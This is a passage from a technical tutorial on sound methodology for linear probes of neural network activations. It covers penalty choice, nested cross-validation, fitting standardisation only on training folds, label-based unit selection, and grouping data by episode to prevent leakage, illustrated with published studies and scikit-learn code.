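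Feature scaling sometimes makes little difference. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports virtually identical performance from classifiers trained on language models' hidden states with and without standardisation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared probes trained on raw hidden vectors with probes trained on the same vectors scaled to length 1, and found close scores for every model and concept tested. A variable that is easy to decode from high-variance directions will remain decodable under almost any reasonable penalty. But the researcher can't know in advance whether a variable is like this, and checking takes only a few more fits.

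### Hewitt and Liang's sweep

Ridge shrinkage is one of several ways to restrict a probe. Hewitt and Liang tried five on the first layer of ELMo, and measured the effect of each on both accuracy and selectivity:

- **Rank.** They forced the linear probe's weight matrix to have a rank as low as 2, so that it could use only a few combinations of the inputs. For probes with hidden layers, they cut the number of hidden units instead, from 1,000 to as few as 2.
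- **Dropout.** They switched off a random 20 to 80 per cent of the probe's inputs, and of its hidden units if it had any, at each training step.
- **Weight decay.** They penalised squared weights, with constants from 0.01 to 10.
- **Training data.** They cut the 39,832 training sentences to 4,000 or 400.
- **Early stopping.** They ended training after a fixed number of steps, from 50,000 down to 1,500, where the default limit was 100,000.

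Limiting the rank, the number of hidden units or the amount of training data worked well for part-of-speech tagging. For finding heads, cutting the training data reduced accuracy substantially, and weight decay was more useful. Early stopping did little for tagging but made the multilayer probes more selective at finding heads. No method worked across a broad range of settings, so a researcher who tested only one value could easily have missed the benefit.

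Hewitt and Liang then used selectivity to hand-pick a setting for each probe. In each cell below, accuracy comes first and selectivity second.

| Task and probe | No restriction | 40% dropout | Hand-picked setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 33.0 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 16.6 |
| Tagging, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 15.4 |
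| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 7.9 |
| Heads, one hidden layer | 92.3 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 6.2 |
| Heads, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 3.0 |

On tagging, cutting the one-hidden-layer probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised selectivity by 12.1 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1. The figure of 10 comes from the paper's table, but the running text gives 45. Most of the original probe's capacity was therefore unnecessary for tagging and useful mainly for memorising. On finding heads, the one-hidden-layer probe gained 6.9 points of selectivity and lost 1.8 of accuracy. The paper says that the right choice of probe gave considerably higher selectivity than dropout in every case, but the bilinear probe was less than half as selective with its hand-picked setting as with dropout.

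Dropout was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, and it raised the selectivity of the linear and bilinear probes but mostly not that of the multilayer ones. Hewitt and Liang don't explain why. A likely reason is that dropout on the inputs of a linear model is a form of ridge penalty. If each input is switched off with probability p and the surviving inputs are scaled up to compensate, the expected squared error is

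‖y − Hw‖² + [p / (1 − p)] × Σ w_j² × (sum of unit j's squared values)

Dropout penalises the linear probe's weights directly, but a probe with 1,000 hidden units still has about 600 active at each training step with 40 per cent dropout. That is enough for memorising, and the probe can store what it memorises in several units at once. Dropout may even help it memorise word types, because the control task requires it to recognise a word in sentences it hasn't seen, and dropout discourages it from relying on details of particular training sentences. The control scores fit this explanation. With dropout, control accuracy on tagging fell from 71.2 to 67.3 per cent for the linear probe but rose from 92.8 to 93.4 per cent for the probe with one hidden layer.

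The usual test of regularisation, checking that it narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, is not enough for probes, because memorising words also improves a probe's accuracy on new sentences that contain them.

### Choosing the penalty and the layer by nested cross-validation

A researcher who tries seven penalties and reports the best cross-validated score has used the test data to make a choice, so the score will tend to be too high. Nested cross-validation prevents this by making all choices inside the training data. Suppose the lever agent had four layers, and the researcher wanted to choose among 4 × 7 = 28 combinations of layer and penalty:

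1. Set aside one outer fold of eight episodes, which leaves 32.
2. Divide the 32 into four inner folds of eight. For each combination, train a probe on three inner folds, score it on the fourth, and rotate until every inner fold has had a turn.
3. Pick the combination with the best average score. Decide in advance how to break ties, for example in favour of the heavier penalty.
4. Train a new probe with that combination on all 32 episodes and test it once on the outer fold.
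5. Repeat from the start for each of the other outer folds, then pool the test predictions.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the number of fits as K_o × (K_i × combinations + 1), where K_o and K_i are the numbers of outer and inner folds. Here that is 5 × (4 × 28 + 1) = 565 fits, which is manageable for linear probes. They also warn against keeping groups of related examples together in the outer folds but not in the inner ones. If steps from one episode fell on both sides of an inner split, a probe could raise its inner score by memorising that episode, and the selected penalty would tend to be too light. The outer test would still be fair, but the probe being tested would have a badly chosen penalty.

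The penalty also needs care in step 4, because the final probe trains on 1,600 vectors and the inner probes trained on 1,200. If C or the ridge λ stays fixed, the penalty becomes a quarter lighter relative to the average loss. Mehrafarin and Konstas avoid this by choosing α, which multiplies the penalty in an objective that averages the loss over examples.

The selected layer and penalty may differ across the five outer folds, so the pooled score measures how well the whole procedure works, not how well any one layer does. To see how accuracy changes through the network, a researcher should run the nested procedure separately for each layer, select only the penalty inside it, and report every layer's score. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), a study of robot-control models, chose the penalty separately for each layer and task by five-fold cross-validation on the training data.

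With plenty of data, a single division into training, validation and test sets can replace the two loops. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) chose both the penalty and the layer on validation stories and broke ties between penalties in favour of the larger one. Reusing the ordinary cross-validation scores takes less computation. For each of three test folds, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) chose the layer that scored best on the other two. This is better than choosing the layer by the score being reported, but it isn't fully nested, because the probes that produced those two scores had the test fold in their training data.

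The range of penalties searched has to be wide enough to include the best one. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) tried seven values of the regularisation parameter C, from 0.0001 to 100, for probes on a network that processes brain recordings. In 45 of 120 cases, the best value tried was at one end of the range, so a better one may lie outside it. When this happens, the researcher should extend the range and search again.

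### Which penalty should the control probe have?

Once the real probe has a penalty, the researcher can give the control probe the same one or tune it separately. The choice can change selectivity a great deal. These invented figures are for the lever probe and the control task that gives each three-step history a random label:

| λ | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
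| 1 | 78% | 73% | 5 |
| 100 | 80% | 65% | 15 |
| 10,000 | 73% | 54% | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 58% | 50% | 8 |

The real probe does best at λ = 100. A control probe with the same penalty scores 65 per cent, so selectivity is 15 points. If the researcher tunes the control probe separately, it does best at λ = 1 and scores 73 per cent, which reduces selectivity to 7 points. A control probe on this kind of task will often do best with a lighter penalty, because telling 64 histories apart requires more directions than telling two levers apart.

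Mehrafarin and Konstas give each control probe the penalty chosen for the real probe on the same fold. This measures how much the probe that produced the 80 per cent could have memorised. It is the better default, because the worry is about that probe. Tuning the control probes separately measures how much any linear probe in the range of penalties could memorise. This comparison is stricter, but it partly describes probes that nobody used.

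Shuffled labels leave nothing to learn, so tuning the penalty separately on them should select the heaviest one available. For continuous targets, a heavy enough penalty makes the probe predict the average every time, which brings R² close to zero. Tikhomirova and Wulff allowed penalties from 1,000 to 10,000 and repeated the same nested procedure on shuffled ratings, yet R² fell as low as −0.58. This suggests that even their heaviest penalty was too light for some layers. If so, the probes on the real ratings may also have been under-regularised in those layers.

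Tuning the penalty to maximise selectivity is riskier. In the lever table, it would lead the researcher to λ = 10,000, where the probe is 7 points below its best accuracy. Selectivity is 4 points higher there only because the control probe has lost even more accuracy. Heavy penalties can also hide variables in quiet directions, so the researcher may conclude that the network lacks a variable that a lighter penalty would have revealed. An unbiased estimate of selectivity also requires data that wasn't used to choose the penalty. Hewitt and Liang chose their settings by hand and reported results on the same development set. Their increase in selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 is too large to be mostly luck, but the smaller gains are less certain.

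When the probe is scored by R² and the control uses shuffled labels, selectivity rises as the probe fits more noise, so maximising selectivity can instead favour a penalty that is too light.

### Reporting a range of penalties

Chun and colleagues list regularisation among the choices that make probe results hard to trust. One response is to use a measure with no penalty to set, such as their separability measure. Description length also reduces the need for tuning. A simpler response is to report real and control accuracy for each layer at every penalty tried, and to mark the penalty selected by nested cross-validation.

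The main probing result in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is that accuracy jumps between layers 8 and 9 of TabPFNv2, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. The researchers refitted the probes on 45 datasets with five values of the regularisation parameter C, from 0.01 to 100, though they did not do the same for a control task. The jump was between 29 and 32 points at every value, so the choice of penalty could not have produced it. Smaller differences were less stable. At layer 2, for example, accuracy was 30.6 per cent at C = 0.01 and 27.5 per cent at C = 1.

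If a probe is accurate only when the penalty is light, it may be memorising if control accuracy rises along with real accuracy. If control accuracy stays low, the variable is more likely to lie in directions where the activity varies little. The researcher can check this by rescaling those directions and fitting the probe again with a heavier penalty.

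## Why fit standardisation on the training folds only?

Standardisation subtracts each hidden unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both of which the researcher has to estimate from data. If they use the whole dataset, the test examples affect how the probe's training inputs are scaled, which is a form of leakage. For standardisation alone, the effect is usually tiny. But fitting every preprocessing step on the training folds only also prevents a much more serious mistake, which is selecting the hidden units that best match the labels before splitting the data.

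### The correct order

For each split, the researcher should take these steps:

1. Calculate the mean μ_j and standard deviation s_j of every unit j on the training folds.
2. Standardise the training vectors with these numbers and train the probe on them.
3. Standardise the test vectors with the same numbers and score the probe.

The standardised value of unit j is

z_j = (h_j − μ_j) / s_j

In the lever example, each of the five splits has its own 256 means and 256 standard deviations, calculated from that split's 1,600 training vectors. If a unit has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20 in the training folds, a test value of 0.70 becomes 2, whatever the other test values are.

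The common mistake is to standardise everything once, before cross-validation. In scikit-learn, the wrong and right versions look like this:

```python
# Wrong: the test episodes affect the means and standard deviations
X_scaled = StandardScaler().fit_transform(X)
cross_val_score(LogisticRegression(), X_scaled, y,
                groups=episode, cv=GroupKFold(n_splits=5))

# Right: every split refits the scaler on its own training folds
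probe = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(), LogisticRegression())
cross_val_score(probe, X, y,
                groups=episode, cv=GroupKFold(n_splits=5))
```

`X` holds the 2,000 hidden vectors, `y` holds their labels and `episode` holds each vector's episode number. The pipeline joins the scaler and the probe into one model, so `cross_val_score` refits both on the training folds of each split. A researcher who also searches for the best penalty should put the whole pipeline inside the search, so that it recomputes the means and standard deviations from the training folds of each inner split too.

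The general rule in the scikit-learn user guide is never to call `fit` on test data. The guide also includes an example of the opposite mistake, scaling the training data but forgetting to scale the test data. The squared error in that example was 62.80 with unscaled test data and 0.90 with test data scaled the same way as the training data.

The means and standard deviations are really part of the probe, as its formula shows when written in terms of the raw activity:

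w · z + b = Σ (w_j / s_j) h_j + (b − Σ w_j μ_j / s_j)

A linear probe on standardised activations is still a linear probe on the original activations, with weights w_j / s_j and a different offset. Estimating s_j from test data therefore uses test data to set the probe's weights.

### Why test examples stop resembling new ones

Many researchers assume that preprocessing before the split is safe if it ignores the labels. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, quote a standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, which allows researchers to select the 1,000 predictors with the highest variance before cross-validation. They also looked at 20 papers published in *Science* over 18 months that used cross-validation or a similar split. Seven appeared to preprocess the whole dataset first, and two of those standardised it. Moscovich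 and Rosset warn that they may have misread some of the papers because they are not experts in most of the fields. They did not measure whether the preprocessing changed any of the papers' results.

A test example that was used to fit the standardisation no longer behaves like a new example. Suppose a researcher subtracts the mean from N independent values with variance σ². Each value has pulled the mean slightly towards itself, so its variance after centring is σ²(1 − 1/N). A new value had no influence on the mean, so its variance after centring is σ²(1 + 1/N). The two variances differ by 0.1 per cent with 2,000 values, but by about 7 per cent with 30. Dividing by the standard deviation has a similar effect. An extreme value inflates the standard deviation of its own set, so no value in a set of ten can be more than 3 standard deviations from the set's mean, whereas a new value can be any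 distance away.

Moscovich and Rosset define the resulting bias as

bias = E[error on test examples − error on new examples]

where both errors come from the same trained model with the same preprocessing. To show that it can be large, they invented a transformation that leaves every example in the dataset unchanged and turns any other example into a fixed value. The model then makes no errors in cross-validation and is useless on new data, however many examples there are. Nobody would preprocess data this way, but the transformation never uses a label.

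Their realistic cases have smaller biases, which can go in either direction. When they selected high-variance features before splitting, the estimated error was too high in every simulation. A feature is more likely to be selected if a test example happens to have an extreme value on it, and a badly estimated weight causes the largest errors on extreme values. In some simulations, the estimated error was so high that a researcher would have rejected a useful model in favour of always predicting zero. Grouping rare categories before splitting made the estimated error too high or too low, depending on the noise and the size of the test set.

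The case closest to standardisation is rescaling before a lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of its weights. With five features, rescaling on all the data made the estimated error too high at every sample size they tried. If a test example has an extreme value on some feature, it increases that feature's estimated standard deviation. Dividing by this larger number shrinks the feature, which makes the penalty on it heavier. The model therefore underuses the very feature on which the test example is extreme. For a simplified lasso on data with no noise, Moscovich and Rosset derive

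bias = p × Cov(c², x²)

where p is the number of features, x is the test example's value on one feature, and c is the amount by which the penalty reduces that feature's weight. They prove that this covariance is positive. With 10,000 features, where the simplified version is a poor guide to the real lasso, the estimated error was not always too high.

In all three cases, the bias disappears as the number of examples n grows, provided the number of features (or categories) stays fixed. If n stays fixed and the number of features p grows, the bias can grow without limit. In a simplified version of the variance-based selection, it approaches p/n. Moscovich and Rosset did not prove this for rescaling, so their result is a reason for caution when standardising wide hidden layers but does not estimate the resulting error.

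### How large the effect is for a probe

A linear probe is less sensitive to leaked scaling than most models. Its offset can absorb any change in the means, and its weights can compensate for any change in the standard deviations. So if the probe has no penalty and its best fit is unique, standardising on all the data gives exactly the same predictions as standardising on the training folds. If the weights are penalised but the offset is not, the leak can affect the probe only by changing how heavily each unit's weight is penalised.

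For the lever probe, this change is small. If the 2,000 vectors were independent, a unit's standard deviation on the training folds would typically differ from its value on all the data by about 0.8 per cent. The effective penalty depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it would change by less than 2 per cent. But vectors from one episode resemble one another, so they are not independent. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about brain recordings, where 600 segments from 30 people count as only 30 independent units for a claim about new people. If each episode counts as a single example, the standard deviations typically differ by about 6 per cent and the penalties by about 11 per cent. Researchers usually try penalties that differ by factors of ten, so even an 11 per cent change would rarely alter the accuracy noticeably.

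Standardising before the split also makes little difference on ordinary tables of data. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran cross-validation on 2,047 datasets, fitting the standardisation either on the training folds only or on all the data. For logistic regression, the average difference in AUROC was 0.000. When Roth cut a subset of the datasets to 50 examples each, standardising before the split raised AUROC by 0.005 on average, and with 500 or more examples the increase was at most 0.001. Reducing the data to its principal components before the split, which researchers often do with hidden activity, added about 0.001 on the full datasets. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) found that standardising eight datasets before the split lowered AUROC by an average of 0.01 percentage points. A third of those comparisons used random forests, which ignore the scale of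 their inputs, so the average slightly understates any effect on the other models.

For a probe with thousands of independent examples, the effect is negligible, and a reader has little reason to distrust an older result just because the researchers standardised before splitting the data. The effect is less certain for a probe with a few dozen examples. Roth's datasets had a median of 18 features, while a hidden layer may have thousands of units, and neither study tested anything like 40 examples with 4,096 units. With more units than examples, many different probes fit the training data perfectly, and the scaling helps determine which one the researcher gets. The bias is probably still smaller than the sampling error of a test on 40 examples, which is several percentage points, but its direction is hard to predict. Standardising correctly takes no more code, so there is no reason to accept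 the risk.

### Choosing units by their labels

Researchers sometimes probe only the units most strongly correlated with the target variable. If they choose these units before splitting the data, the test labels influence the choice, which can greatly inflate the probe's test accuracy.

*The Elements of Statistical Learning* gives an example with 50 samples and 5,000 predictors. The predictors are random numbers unrelated to the labels, so any classifier's true error is 50 per cent. But if a researcher picks the 100 predictors most correlated with the labels across all 50 samples before running cross-validation, the estimated error averages about 3 per cent. With 50 samples, a random predictor's correlation with the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the best 100 out of 5,000 all have correlations of roughly 0.33 or more. Stanford's course notes *K-fold cross-validation*, which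 use a similar example, explain that cross-validation doesn't catch this because the selected predictors are correlated with the labels in every fold, including the one held out for testing.

The mistake has affected published research. In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) re-examined claims that a handful of genes could identify cancers almost perfectly. One dataset had 62 tissue samples, each with measurements of 2,000 genes. Choosing three genes using all the samples gave a cross-validated error of 6.5 per cent. Repeating the selection within each training set gave an error of about 15 per cent for rules with more than seven genes. They then shuffled the labels 20 times, so that there was nothing to learn. Selecting 128 genes using all the samples still gave an average error close to zero, while repeating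 the selection within each training set gave an error of 40 to 45 per cent.

The bias is largest when there are many features and few examples. In Roth's datasets with fewer features than examples, selecting features before the split raised AUROC by only 0.001 on average. The average increase was 0.018 in datasets with more than one feature for every ten examples, and the increase reached 0.10 in some datasets with about as many features as examples. Most probes have more than one feature for every ten examples. The lever probe has 256 units and 2,000 vectors, or just over one unit for every ten vectors, and more than six units for every episode.

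Suppose each of the lever agent's units held one random value throughout each episode, unrelated to the levers. Across 40 episodes, the ten units most correlated with the better lever would have correlations of about 0.33 or more. A probe that added up these ten units with the right signs would classify about 90 per cent of episodes correctly, and cross-validation would give a similar figure. Having 50 vectors per episode would not help, because they all share one label.

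Putting the selection in the pipeline fixes this, for example with `make_pipeline(StandardScaler(), SelectKBest(k=10), LogisticRegression())`. For each split, the pipeline then selects ten units using only the training folds. The selected units may differ between splits. If they differ a lot, the researcher should not describe any one set of ten as the units that encode the variable.

### Centring each episode on its own mean

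A researcher might also standardise recordings of an agent by subtracting each episode's average hidden activity, to make the episodes comparable. If a variable stays fixed within each episode, this removes the differences between episodes that the probe needs to decode it.

Suppose a unit's activity is +1 plus noise throughout every right-is-better episode, and −1 plus noise throughout every left-is-better episode. Subtracting each episode's mean removes the +1 and the −1, leaving only noise.

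The result holds however the network encodes the better lever. After centring, the 50 vectors of each episode sum to zero. They also share one label, so the sum of label times activity is zero for every episode and unit. In the ridge regression equation, (HᵀH + λI)w = Hᵀy, the right-hand side is therefore zero, and so are all the weights. Logistic regression also reaches its minimum loss with every weight at zero. The probe always predicts the more common training label, so its chance-level accuracy is not evidence about whether the network encodes the better lever.

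Centring each episode can be reasonable for a variable that changes from step to step, such as whether the last payoff was high, because it removes unrelated differences between episodes. But the episode's mean includes later steps, so a centred vector from step 5 depends on the agent's activity at steps 6 to 50 and can't show what information the agent had at step 5. Subtracting the training-fold mean avoids both problems.

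### Scaling the test set by its own statistics

Some researchers standardise the training and test data separately, each with its own mean and standard deviation, typically by calling `fit_transform` on both. The probe is still trained without test data, but each test prediction depends on the other test examples. This method would not work on a single new vector, because the vector equals its own mean, so centring would reduce it to zeros, and its standard deviation is zero.

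Standardising a test fold by its own statistics can lower the accuracy. If all eight episodes in a test fold were right-is-better, subtracting the fold's own mean would remove the activity that marks them as right-is-better. It can also make a probe seem more robust than it is. Suppose the researcher tests the lever probe on a new version of the game in which every unit's activity is higher by a constant amount. Standardising the new recordings by their own statistics removes this shift, so the probe may score well. A monitor that used the original means and checked one vector at a time might fail on the same recordings. Adjusting to a batch of new data is legitimate if such batches will be available when the probe is in use, but the researcher should then report the result as accuracy on batches.

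## Why split the data by episode?

Information about the test data can also reach a probe through training examples that closely resemble the test examples. If the researcher assigned the 2,000 lever vectors to folds at random instead of by episode, vectors from the same episode could appear in both the training and test data. The probe could then score well by using features that identify the episode to predict its label, even if the network had computed nothing about the levers.

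### How a random split leaks

A recurrent network computes each hidden vector partly from the previous one, so consecutive vectors are usually similar. In the lever game, they also share a label. If the researcher assigns steps to five folds at random, the training set contains on average 39 of the other 49 vectors from a test vector's episode. For about 95 per cent of test vectors, it contains at least one vector from an adjacent step.

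In an extreme case, each episode's 50 vectors form a tight cluster whose position is unrelated to the levers. The 40 clusters then behave like 40 points. The probe has 257 adjustable numbers, so by Cover's formula it can fit any labelling of 40 points in general position, even one decided by coin tosses. If each cluster has vectors in both the training and test sets, a boundary that puts its training vectors on the correct side puts its test vectors there too, so expected accuracy is close to 100 per cent. With whole-episode folds, the probe trains on 32 clusters and is tested on the other eight. Training on the 32 doesn't help it predict the labels of the eight, so its expected accuracy is 50 per cent.

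A probe can recognise episodes even when their clusters are loose. Suppose the episodes' average vectors vary independently in all 256 units, and the steps of each episode scatter just as widely around their own average. Under a random split, a least-squares probe would still get more than 95 per cent of the coin-toss labels right, because it combines small differences across many units while the scatter in those units largely cancels out. Real hidden activity has fewer independent directions, which makes episodes harder to recognise, but there are only 40 to tell apart.

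Anything that lasts through an episode can distinguish it from other episodes. In the lever game, this might be a run of lucky payoffs at the start, if the network carries its effects forward. In other games it might be the map, the colours or the starting position.

Variables that change slowly during an episode can leak too. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026), a study of networks that learn to predict how a scene will develop, first tested a velocity probe on randomly chosen video frames and reported an R² of about 0.86. The researchers concluded that this score was spurious, because consecutive frames are so alike that the training set contained near-copies of the test frames, and they switched to splitting by episode.

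Repeating a random split with new seeds doesn't reveal the leak. Baygin and colleagues point out that the scores may agree closely because every repetition has it.

### Measuring the leak with a control task

The per-episode control task, which shuffles the labels among whole episodes, can measure this leak if the researcher runs it under both kinds of split. The results might look like this:

| Split | Real labels | One random label per episode |
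|---|---|---|
| Random steps | 97% | 93% |
| Whole episodes | 80% | 50% |

Under the random split, the probe gets 93 per cent on labels that the network cannot have learned, so the 97 per cent on the real labels is almost no evidence about the levers. The researcher should report the 80 per cent. If the control had scored about 50 per cent under the random split as well, the probe could not have been recognising episodes, and the two scores on the real labels should have been close.

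Subtracting the control score does not correct the problem with the random split. The whole-episode score is 22.5 points above the 57.5 per cent for always answering "right", which suggests that the activity carries information about the better lever. The random split gives a selectivity of only 4 points, which would suggest that the activity carries hardly any. The selectivity is this low because recognising episodes has already pushed both of the random split's scores close to 100 per cent.

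Leakage accounts for only part of the drop from 97 to 80 per cent. Both probes train on 1,600 vectors, but these come from all 40 episodes under the random split and only 32 under the grouped split. A probe trained on 40 episodes and tested on new ones would probably score slightly above 80 per cent.

For a variable that changes during the episode, the researcher can shuffle whole label sequences, as *Refit the Probe* did. Under a random split, the control probe can still learn slowly changing labels from neighbouring steps.

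### When the group predicts the label

The choice of split matters most when examples from the same group tend to share a label and the probe can identify the group. For example, in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a language model's answers were correct on ScientistQA, a set of questions in which the model chooses between two scientists. Several questions concern the same person. For the Llama model, 1,077 questions fell into 335 groups.

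One classifier was a multilayer probe on the model's hidden activity. The other used their own method, which removes influential words from the question and measures how the model's preference between the two names changes. The table gives AUROC on questions where the model had shown knowledge of the relevant facts.

| Model | Classifier | Grouped by person | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Multilayer probe | 0.765 | 0.904 |
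| Llama | Word removal | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Mistral | Multilayer probe | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Mistral | Word removal | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Qwen | Multilayer probe | 0.713 | 0.863 |
| Qwen | Word removal | 0.861 | 0.887 |

The random split raised the probe's AUROC by 0.14 to 0.19, but the word-removal classifier's by less than 0.03. On Mistral, the probe appears to be the better classifier under the random split, but it is far worse than the word-removal classifier when the researchers keep each person's questions together.

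A likely reason is that a probe can identify the people in the question from the hidden activity. If the model is usually right about one scientist and usually wrong about another, the probe can use their identities to predict the model's errors without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer. The word-removal classifier receives only 127 numbers, many of which describe changes in the model's preferences, so it has less information for identifying people.

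The exact gaps between the grouped and random scores are uncertain. The paper's running text gives the Llama probe a grouped AUROC of 0.730, not 0.765. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the grouped scores come from five-fold cross-validation and the random scores from separate 80/20 splits. This difference in method probably matters little, because the classifiers were trained on similar amounts of data in both cases.

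### How a leak can push accuracy below chance

Leakage lowers the score when related examples have opposite labels. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on NQ-Swap, a dataset of questions paired with passages. Each question appears twice, once with a passage that contradicts what the language model learned in training and once with a passage that doesn't. The probe had to use the model's hidden activations to tell the two versions apart.

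When Yen split the 852 vectors at random, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Keeping both versions of a question on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56. Under the random split, most test vectors had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label. A probe that learned to recognise the near-copy would give the test vector the near-copy's label, which would be wrong.

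With 80 per cent of the vectors in the training set, a probe that only recognised questions would be wrong whenever the other version of the question was in that set, and right half the time otherwise. Its accuracy would be about 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent. Accuracy well below chance therefore suggests that the split has separated pairs.

The leak also makes comparisons between layers unreliable, because it distorts accuracy most at layers where the two versions of a question look most alike. At the best layer, accuracy was about 0.88 when pairs were kept together. Yen concludes that accuracy under a leaky split should not be used to choose a layer.

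Splitting pairs across folds doesn't always matter, though. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect whether an earlier answer in the text had been replaced with a wrong one. The data included a clean version and at least one corrupted version of each of 500 problems. At the best layer of each of five models, AUROC was between 0.991 and 0.997 when versions of one problem could fall in different folds. Keeping all versions of a problem in the same fold changed AUROC by at most 0.003.

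Recognising a problem could not have helped these probes, because each problem had both labels. It could have hurt them, as it did on NQ-Swap, but clean and corrupted text were evidently much easier for a probe to tell apart than Yen's two versions were at layer 8. Goel and colleagues also compared the splits only at each model's best layer, where a misleading near-copy has the least influence.

### When the split changes little

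A leak can exist without causing a high score. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained a probe to tell apart two copies of a language model fine-tuned on different random sets of questions. The probe's AUROC was suspiciously close to 1. Some of the hidden vectors, each an average over a whole text, were identical or nearly identical, which can happen with short or formulaic answers. Ordinary cross-validation had put some of these duplicates in different folds.

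Zolfaghari then kept each cluster of near-duplicates in one fold. AUROC was still between about 0.99 and 1 from the first layer onwards. The extra training had changed the activity in a way that the probe could detect without near-duplicates shared between folds. In the study's main experiment, on models trained to give correct or incorrect answers, keeping both answers to a question in one fold lowered AUROC by less than 0.007 for most models and never by more than 0.0192.

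The split also made little difference in Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave language models sequences of 20,000 letters produced by random processes with hidden states. The target variable was the belief state, which is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after reading the letters so far. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and compared three ways of testing them:

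| Training positions | Test positions | Median R² at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random 1,000 | Other 4,000 in the same sequence | 0.986 |
| First 1,000 | Next 4,000 in the same sequence | 0.970 |
| Random 1,000 | All 5,000 in a different sequence | 0.976 |

The medians cover 240 combinations of language model and process. The belief state usually covers most of its range within 1,000 positions, and the same linear rule works almost as well on a new sequence. When a probe can learn the real relationship this accurately, recognising neighbouring positions adds little to its accuracy.

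Something similar may explain two results from outside probing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, trained a small network to estimate how many steps apart two hidden states are, and used it to guide an agent between two rooms. The agent reached its goal in 97.0 per cent of tests when the network trained on all the recorded episodes, and in 96.7 per cent when the training data left out every episode that supplied a test.

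Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, measured the effect of leakage on networks that predict the flight of a small drone. Shulman replaced a quarter of the 16,000 training examples with examples from the 26 test flights, keeping the amount of training data and everything else the same. The leak lowered the error in predicted position after one second by 12.1 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.262 metres, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference narrowly included zero (−0.0735 to 0.0011 metres). Shulman had chosen this measure in advance and reports the result as negative, although the intervals for predictions half a second and two seconds ahead excluded zero.

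A 12 per cent reduction is fairly small, given that most of the added examples came from the stretches of flight used for testing. The same physics applies to every flight, so a network that has learned it gains little from examples taken from the test recording.

Nobody could have known before these studies were run that the split would matter so little in them. A researcher who already has the group labels can check how much it matters by running the probe twice, once with the data split by group and once without.

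### Brain recordings with two kinds of group

Researchers who decode brain activity have the same problem, and their data is often grouped by both person and text. *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2023) examined models that turn brain recordings into text. When several people are given the same texts, a random split can leak information by putting related brain signals or the same text in both the training and test sets. A model with a text generator can then do well by memorising the training texts.

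The researchers tested existing ways of splitting the data and found that only their own prevented both leaks. They also took a model trained under one of the older splits and tested it on new data with no leakage. Its BLEU-1 score, which measures how many of the predicted words occur in the true text, fell from 49.56 to 18.43. BLEU-3, which also requires matching runs of two and three words, fell from 21.07 to 0.00. The original test had made the model look partly able to predict text from brain activity, when it could hardly reproduce a phrase.

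If each person takes in each text, holding out only people leaves the test texts in the training data. The researcher has to hold out some people and some texts, test only on the held-out people's recordings of the held-out texts, and train only on the other people's recordings of the other texts. If a fifth of the people and a fifth of the texts are held out, 64 per cent of the recordings are available for training, 4 per cent are available for testing, and the other 32 per cent go unused in that round.

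### What to group by

The right way to group the data depends on what the probe's accuracy is supposed to show. Baygin and colleagues recommend asking what will be new when the model is used. For the lever agent, the claim is that the probe can decode the better lever in an episode it hasn't seen, so each episode is one group.

Splitting by episode is enough only if the episodes are independent. Suppose the researcher had instead recorded the agent four times on each of ten random seeds, and each seed fixed the better lever and the payoffs. Episodes with the same seed would share a label and much of their history, so the researcher would have to split by seed. The same applies to games with a limited number of levels or maps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tested its Sokoban probes on 1,000 episodes played on levels from a separate validation set. If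 a test level had also appeared in the probe's training data, the probe could have learned where the agent tends to go on that level.

When a robot carries out a task from start to finish, the whole attempt, or episode, is often the natural group to keep together. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025), which probed a robot-control model for facts such as how objects are arranged, put each episode entirely in the training set or the test set. It also removed labels that rarely changed, since a probe can score well on those by always giving the same answer.

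A language-model agent may attempt the same task many times. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) trained probes to predict from an agent's hidden activity whether an attempt would fail. A hard task produces many failures, so a probe trained on some attempts at it could predict failure in others by identifying the task. The researchers kept all attempts at one task in the same fold, both when testing the probes and when choosing the penalty.

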